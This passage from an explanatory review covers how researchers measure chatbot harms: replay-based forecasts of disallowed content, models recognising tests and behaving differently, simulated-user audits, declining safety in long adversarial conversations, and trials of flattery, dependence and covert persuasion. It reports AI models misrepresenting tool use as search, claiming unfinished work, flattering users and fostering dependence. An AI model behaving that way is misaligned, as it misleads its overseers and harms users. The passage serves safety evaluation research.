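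The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size gives a forecast of 15 or 6.7. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day.

OpenAI's most prominent result covers 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change. Replay had no advantage in predicting the direction of large changes in the most obviously toxic outputs, since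 both methods got all three changes in hate and the one in harassment right.

The predictions for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test, because the researchers registered all 20 publicly in advance. They filed a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set about six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Overall, the revised forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. In six of nine categories, they beat estimates based on the difficult prompts, but the researchers corrected errors in this comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't regard the result as confirmatory.

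### Forecasts for hate, harassment and self-harm

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts below were made without knowledge of the outcomes. Williams and colleagues produced the others in retrospect.

| Category | Model | Failed difficult prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 20.2 | 38.0 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 27.6 | 17.8 |
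| Hate | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Harassment | GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| Harassment | GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecasts were roughly right, unlike the rates measured on the difficult prompts. For harassment, they were too low all three times, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Multiplying by a constant might correct such a consistent error, but the forecasts for hate were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The worst forecast for self-harm was 1.3 per 100,000, when the real rate was 5. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three replies in 200,000 conversations, so chance could explain much of that error.

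For GPT-5.4, the assumption of no change beat the simulation in only four of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, but those four (harassment, self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance) are among the most likely to hurt the user. Replies that encouraged unhealthy dependence on the assistant rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, while the simulation's forecast was 10.6. This may be because each replay adds only one new reply to the end of a conversation with an older model. If the new model draws people into dependence gradually, a single reply might not show it. However, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns in early experiments.

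The researchers separated two sources of error. The first is that the replay may not reproduce the real product exactly, for example because it uses different software to generate replies or because a web search now returns different pages. To measure this, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. The second is that people may talk to the new model about different things. To measure this, they had GPT-5.4 answer both older conversations from GPT-5.2 and newer ones of its own.

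The imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. With a perfect replay, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

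The observed rates need careful interpretation too, because they count what the judge flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would produce 10 false alarms per 100,000, twice the observed rate for self-harm. OpenAI's harassment category also covers abuse directed at any person or group. It would include a cruel message that a user asked the assistant to write to a colleague, so 63.4 per 100,000 is not the rate at which GPT-5.4 abused its own users.

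OpenAI now publishes such forecasts before releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break the harassment policy. This may not be comparable with the much higher figure for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation since then. For the same reason, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Forecasts are useful mainly because people can check them afterwards, and each change to the method makes that harder.

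### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

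The forecasts were more accurate than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Almost all of them (95%) were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, for behaviours whose rates differed by up to 10,000 times. In the main study's version, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. When comparing two models, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which would do better in 64% of cases, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

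Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for six categories involving longer tasks and tool use, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About 67% of the sampled conversations have two or fewer user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Such a set would probably miss a problem that emerges only in long chats, as Microsoft said Bing's did. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may also say little about suicide or abuse.

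Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage in measuring toxic outputs than in measuring dishonesty. OpenAI's judge needs to read a model's private reasoning, which outsiders generally can't see, to decide whether the model hid its uncertainty, but not to identify disallowed content. Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. But they could check WildChat's forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic, and they acknowledge that the judge may favour models from its own company. Other companies would have to make the same check on their private data before anyone could rely on WildChat to estimate how often their models produce toxic outputs.

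### When a model recognises the test

Every method so far assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Some models can tell a test from real use, and may then behave better because they expect to be graded, or more carelessly because they think nothing real is at stake. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

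The distortion can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but insults the user in 0.05% of the conversations it takes to be real. The test will show a rate of 0.2 × 0.05%, or 0.01%, which is a fifth of the true rate. A larger test would only estimate that 0.01% more precisely, and the 3/n bound would not be a valid limit on the true rate.

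Williams and colleagues examined how far replay solves this problem. They gave complete conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. The conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of conversations in conventional alignment tests. For replayed conversations, every measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

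But none of the conventional tests in this comparison measured toxicity. They were coding tasks, mathematics and other question sets, and tests for scheming or cheating. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations, so a model might have about as much trouble recognising them as a test as it has with replayed conversations. Replay's advantage for measuring toxicity may therefore come more from its representative mix of messages than from being hard to recognise as a test.

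Replays also seem to be less convincing when the assistant uses tools. In replayed coding tasks, another model has to imitate the programs and services that the assistant would normally use. OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so the last figure isn't a clean baseline. When a judge model was shown a real version and a replay and asked to pick the real one, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

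Suspicion of being tested doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour in that test. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model showed signs of suspecting a test. But this comparison can exclude only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion in its reasoning.

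## What tests with simulated users can and cannot show

Suppose an anxious person asks an assistant every evening whether a friend is angry with them, and the assistant always replies kindly that the friend is probably just busy. Nobody grading one of these replies would object. But after three months, the user may have stopped asking the friend and may find it harder to get through an evening without reassurance.

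In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2025), Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues call behaviour like this compositional, meaning that each reply can look harmless but repeating the pattern does damage. They call behaviour emergent if it appears only after several turns, as Microsoft said Bing's hostility did. A test that grades one reply to one message will miss both kinds.

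Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish harmful content from an effect on a person. A grader can tell from reading a reply that it is abusive, but not whether a manipulative sentence changed someone's decision or a friendly reply made someone dependent, because those are facts about the user. They therefore argue for interactive tests, which follow a conversation with a user who responds, or measure how using an assistant affects people over time. A language model can play the user in a conversation, but measuring effects requires people. It would be unethical to give suicidal people a risky chatbot to see whether they get worse, which is a large part of the appeal of simulated users.

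### How a simulated conversation works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026; later published in *Nature Medicine*) reports 810 simulated conversations with nine models. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 personas for the simulated users, combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan, or closeness to the chatbot. Each persona talked to each model three times.

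Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, reading each reply before writing its next message. It was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure, but it could not simply ask for instructions for self-harm or violence. The conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed. Judge models then scored every reply and the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

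Concerning behaviour was worst with the personas for psychosis and mania. Healthy personas who wanted the same six things got significantly better replies. The researchers' explanation is that support that helps most people can worsen a particular person's illness. For example, enthusiasm about a bold plan might encourage a timid person but make a manic person more reckless.

Scores also got worse as conversations went on. The design probably contributed, because the simulated user pushed for a failure and stopped once it seemed to have one, so the last reply would often be the worst. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that one bad reply leads to another. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale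 than in an unaltered continuation. This improvement was small, but it did not fade significantly.

The judge's scores for single replies correlated only moderately with those of 27 clinicians (0.49), but the clinicians agreed even less with one another (0.41), so the judge was about as good as another clinician at this task. Its scores for whole conversations agreed better with a psychiatrist's (0.73), though that psychiatrist was the paper's first author.

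Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Anthropic's models had also played the user and the judge, so the researchers retested Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. They concluded that favouritism could not explain Sonnet's lead, but they compared this 1.9 with the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received from Anthropic's judge. For a fair comparison, they would have needed to retest the other models with GPT-5 in both roles too.

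### What happens in longer conversations

Ten turns is short for someone who talks to an assistant every day. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer exchanges with three open models. One copy of a model was the assistant, and another copy played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request. There were two such requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A safety classifier labelled between 85% and 100% of first replies as safe, depending on the model and request. That fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first. (The paper counts messages from both sides, so it describes these as depths of 11 and 101.)

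Two requests and one classifier are too few to estimate how common such a decline is, and its cause is unclear. The simulated user's messages generally became milder while the assistant's replies became less safe, so Salmani and Lewis suspect that the accumulated history matters more than the latest message. They acknowledge that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim. The simulated user may also have slipped out of its role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model talking to itself drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. A conversation between two copies of a model may develop in ways that a conversation with a person would not.

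In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts, usually no longer than 20 messages, and had other models write a new reply to each user message. As in OpenAI's replays, there is no simulated user, and nobody responds to the new replies. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. GPT-4o showed the delusion-related behaviours in 50.3% of the replies judged for them, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4.

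The researchers then added more of the original conversation before some of these stretches. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour, 100 extra messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship-related behaviour by about six, so copying earlier bad replies doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. These results are a better reason to worry about long conversations than those from simulated attackers, because the users weren't trying to make the model misbehave. The percentages don't describe ordinary use, though, because the researchers deliberately selected harmful conversations.

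### Replies to users in crisis

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 models give enough help to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The later messages are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on the assistant's replies.

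Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the lists and clinicians rewrote them, giving each criterion a weight. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether the assistant's last reply met each criterion. The score is the weighted share that it met:

score = (total weight of criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

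The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those about calming the situation. Testing only for harmful content would have missed most of these shortcomings.

The most prominent result is that models often recognised a crisis but left out some of the help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one for directing the user to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion and found that 94.5% of them offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which amounts to 0.055 × 35.3%, or about 2%, of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis. More often, the advice was incomplete or generic. Some of the "missed" help had also appeared earlier in the conversation,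 where it didn't count but the user could still scroll up to it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a report on the research for TIME (Nix, 2026), therefore overstates the problem in its summary, which says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

The scores favour long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The top model's median reply was 747 words, which may be more than someone in a crisis will read. A simple adjustment for length moved that model from first place to seventh.

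The researchers also hoped to find where conversations went wrong. Clinicians agreed reasonably well about the final replies, but when they labelled every turn, their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of about 0.03), so the researchers dropped that analysis. This is a problem for studying harms that build up gradually, because even experts may not agree on when the harm began.

### How simulated users differ from people

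Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same assistant. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of pushing back as people would. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated customers also rated it too generously.

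The researchers combined these differences into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The study compared simulators with crowd workers acting out customer-service problems, so the gap could be larger or smaller for people who are really distressed.

Two other papers suggest that the problem isn't limited to customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. It found that the simulators missed some of the ways real people behave and produced behaviors that real people didn't show. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated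 users were predictable and wrote unusually tidy messages. A person having a panic attack may behave unpredictably and write messy messages.

Simulated users also drift out of character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages in which models played students with ADHD, and measured how far the students' symptoms moved from where they had started. Repeating the full description of the student during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and short reminders reduced it by 22% to 27%. The best method, in which another model checked for specific changes and wrote corrections, reduced it by 87%. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained models to stay consistent when playing patients, students and chat partners,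 and cut inconsistency by more than 55%. But a consistent character can still be unrealistic, because real patients sometimes contradict themselves and their symptoms can change.

Stereotyping is harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that simulated members of marginalised groups misrepresent those groups and make their members seem too alike. Simulated users with mental illness could have similar flaws. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each vulnerable persona one main condition and one aim, but a real person may have both depression and psychosis, and may want reassurance in the morning and help with a dangerous plan at night.

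### Does passing the test mean that users will be safe?

A failure in a test with simulated users shows that a model can behave badly in at least one conversation, even if that conversation is unusual. Concluding from a pass that users will be safe requires assuming that the test conversations resemble real ones, that any harm would show in the text, that people react as simulated users do, and that the product stays the same.

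There is some evidence for the first assumption. Weilnhammer and colleagues' clinicians rated 80% of the simulated exchanges they saw as broadly plausible or better, and only 1% as clearly artificial. However, believable exchanges can still contain the wrong mix of people and problems. Where the danger lies in what users ask for, a test doesn't need to resemble ordinary use if it is harder, because an assistant that stays safe with someone who is trying to make it fail should usually cope with someone who isn't. This doesn't apply to conversation length, where the tests are easier than real life. Weilnhammer and colleagues' longest conversations had 20 messages, while Moore and colleagues drew theirs from a collection of 391,562 messages.

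A small number of conversations also limits what a test can show. The 810-conversation audit had only 90 per model. Even if those 90 had been a random sample of real conversations, and all of them had been clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3.3% of conversations by the 3/n rule. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the personas were chosen to be difficult, but the audit can't show how much lower.

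The second assumption conflicts with Ibrahim and colleagues' point that some harms are effects on a person. As a partial solution, they suggest that if experiments with people show that a behaviour leads to a harm, testers can then look for the behaviour alone, much as doctors treat high blood pressure as a warning of a stroke. The tests described here don't yet have that evidence. *DelusionEval* comes closest, because its conversations come from people who reported harm. But without similar conversations from people who weren't harmed, it can't show which of the 16 behaviours caused the harm. Rein and colleagues say they don't claim that their scores track real-world harm.

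To test an assistant's behaviour, a simulated user only has to write what a person might plausibly write next, so the third assumption isn't false merely because a simulated user has no health or savings to lose. But the assistant's behaviour depends heavily on what the user writes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the user's message just before a concerning reply with a calmer one, the new reply was much less concerning. If a simulated user accepts a gentle correction where a person with a fixed delusion would keep arguing, the test is too easy. Instructing the simulated user to provoke a failure may compensate for this, or make the test too hard. Comparing simulated users with real patients' transcripts would help to show which, but it wouldn't show what people do after they close the app.

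The last assumption often fails even before the company updates the product, because researchers usually test the model without the company's instructions, filters and memory of past chats. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviours in 50.3% of its new replies to existing conversations, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. They suggest that features of the original product, such as memory, may have made the original replies worse. But they had picked those conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably have looked better even with an identical product. It isn't clear how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

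Filters can also make a product worse. One model in *DistressBench* returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. It gave no response in 34.2% of the conversations about escalating agitation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

A company can deal with much of this by testing the complete product and repeating the test after every update, which is far cheaper with simulated users than with people. Assistants that remember past conversations are harder to test, because the information they store about each user keeps changing even when the company changes nothing. Testing for this would require a simulated user with a realistic history of weeks or months who stays in character throughout.

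## Effects on users over days, weeks and months

To find out whether an assistant makes real people lonelier, more dependent or more distressed, researchers usually question the same people several times.

### Exposures and effects

A one-off exposure is a single contact with some kind of output, such as one threat. Exposure is repeated when a user keeps getting the same kind of output, such as an anxious person who gets the same reassurance every evening. How long an effect lasts is separate from how often the exposure happens. One threat might still bother someone a month later, while daily flattery might please someone for ten minutes at a time and have no lasting effect. No standard line divides short-term from long-term effects. The trials described below lasted between two and eight weeks, which is short compared with the years some people will spend using an assistant.

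Ten exposures may not have ten times the effect of one. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that a request for personal details may become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and that a later reply may undo the damage from an earlier one. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for following users across conversations because timing also matters. In their example, someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but someone who mentions them in ten weekly conversations may be getting ill.

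Studies also differ in whether they measure use, reported feelings or clinical outcomes. Spending more minutes a day with an assistant isn't a harm in itself, because people also use a product more when it helps them. Reported feelings, such as loneliness scored on a questionnaire, are closer to harm, but a slightly worse score is not an illness. Clinical outcomes are diagnoses, suicide attempts, and changes in symptoms large enough for a clinician to act on. Nearly all the evidence so far is about use and reported feelings.

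### What trials, field studies and panels can establish

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which assistant, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the assistants are probably the reason. Mitchell and colleagues list three drawbacks: people drop out of long trials, they may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and most trials end within weeks.

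Field studies observe people who use assistants for their own purposes. They can cover far more people and more natural behaviour than experiments, but users decide whether to use an assistant and how much, so a field study can't easily show that the assistant caused a change in them. Companies also hold most of the data.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get closer to a causal answer. They identified 3,451 users of the companion chatbot Replika on Reddit, a discussion site, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then compared these users with similar people who had not posted about Replika:

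effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The Replika users' posts came to contain more language about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts, grief and other people. The formula gives the effect of Replika only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Bereavement could easily break that assumption, because it might lead someone both to try a companion chatbot and to write sadder posts. The rise in language about grief makes this a real possibility.

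A panel study surveys the same people at intervals. It shares the main weakness of a field study, since researchers don't assign participants to use a chatbot or not. It can show which change came first, but not whether one caused the other. Someone whose marriage is failing may turn to a chatbot in March and report feeling lonely in June, but would have been lonely without the chatbot too.

### Heavy use and loneliness

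*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

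The first report, from March 2025, described small differences between conditions after controlling for how much people had used the chatbot. The updated version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

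The small differences in the first report deserved little weight even before the update, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to a condition. If an engaging voice leads contented people to chat longer, the heavy users of the voice will include more contented people than the heavy users of text. Comparing people with equal use would then make the voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

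The absence of significant effects in the update is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Researchers usually express a difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. With n people in each of two groups, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

at the usual threshold. Each way of talking had about 327 people, so the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis allowed for people's scores at the start. Smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. And because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

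The link between heavy use and loneliness attracts the most attention, but Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use. The link could therefore arise because lonely people use chatbots more. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 participants are lonely from the start, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. If 60% of the lonely participants and 20% of the others become heavy users, 300 of the 400 heavy users (75%) will be lonely, compared with 200 of the 600 light users (33%).

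Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start would remove this bias, but not bias from events during the trial. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

The remedy is to assign people to use a chatbot or do something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot or ten minutes of word games. In another trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did,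 but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal.

Two weeks of daily chatting didn't noticeably make these students lonelier. A large, rapid effect would probably have shown up, but a slow one might not have. New students also have many chances to meet people, so the result may not hold for someone who rarely leaves home.

### A trial of flattery

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of the user who gets reassurance every evening. In this three-week trial, 1,364 American adults each used a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. All three assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which tends to flatter people by default, so the researchers ran the neutral assistant's replies through the model a second time to remove any praise or agreement.

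Participants given an assistant were to have 12 conversations with it about their own lives, without knowing which version they had. The researchers chose topics where the assistant's agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Only one of the four main outcomes differed significantly between the flattering and neutral assistants. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but flattery weakened this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. Flattery had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they thought themselves better than average.

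The finding in the title, that human interaction became less satisfying, comes from a measure the researchers had registered in advance as exploratory. People with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with human interaction at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People with the flattering assistant didn't spend less time with others, and their general mood was no worse.

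It isn't clear that the effects built up. Users' shift towards asking the assistant for advice appeared early and then persisted, but their feeling that it understood them grew over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues stopped measuring when the trial ended, so they can't show whether anything lasted once people stopped using the assistant, though they write that flattery can have "lasting effects".

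They also argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. That is true if the effects are real and persist, but we can't tell from this trial how many people, if any, lost a friend or became ill.

### An app designed to help

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app intended to improve people's lives. Its chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers gave some of 486 students at three American colleges access to the app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Students with the app used it on about 3.5 days a week, although the researchers had asked for only two.

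After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. Their loneliness fell slightly faster, and they reported a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Most students weren't ill at the start, so there was little room for clinical improvement.

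There are several reasons for caution. Students knew whether they had been given Flourish or put on a waiting list, so hope or gratitude may explain part of the benefit. The p-values for loneliness, belonging and resilience were between 0.03 and 0.05, and none of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

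The benefits, if real, are compatible with the results on flattery because the studies made different comparisons. Cachia and colleagues compared an app that sends people back to their friends with no app at all, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. An assistant could be better for people than no assistant but worse for them than a less flattering version.

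### A year with a companion

No trial described here lasted long enough to show effects over a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots and how much they used them for companionship and confided in them, and measured well-being with a broad questionnaire.

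Intensive users tended to remain so, and those who were still intensive users a year later reported lower well-being. The links were very small. Each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. After adjusting for continued use and initial well-being, the researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being.

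The researchers' explanation is that chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). The researchers multiplied the two coefficients to estimate the effect of this displacement on well-being, which came to about −0.02.

But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the data would look much the same if unhappy people withdrew from their friends and then turned to chatbots. The paper says that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link with well-being. For intensity, though, contact explained −0.02 and left −0.06 unexplained. The unexplained part wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't complete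 the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

More frequent surveys can better show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them every quarter, according to 404 Media. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both findings could be true, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Because the results depend so much on how loneliness is measured, they are a poor basis for telling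 users that their chatbots are making them lonely.

### When repetition doesn't add up

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations people have can give a badly wrong estimate of the combined effect, as an experiment on political persuasion shows. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant, and one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

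Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

Part of the explanation is that the persuasion seldom happened. Only 60% of the people assigned to the covert assistant ever had a conversation in which basic income came up, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the instruction had no effect on the other 40%, its average effect on those who were exposed was

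0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So missed exposure can't explain most of the difference. The covert arguments were also brief, since the assistant raised the subject at most once per conversation and mentioned it in passing.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test in the same project, they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. This was a one-off exposure, so repetition isn't necessary for an effect that lasts weeks either.

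The experiment shows that people can use an assistant for weeks with little exposure to the content being studied, and that a laboratory effect may shrink a great deal in ordinary use. People assigned to the covert assistant had on average only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment doesn't show what daily persuasion would do. Its results also may not apply to toxic outputs, because a change of opinion about basic income isn't a harm, and a threat may not work like an argument. Anyone studying toxic outputs would need to record how many each person saw.

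### Experiments with hostile machines

None of these trials was designed to expose people to insults, threats or disturbing content, although the second item of the 2024 proposal was about such exposure.

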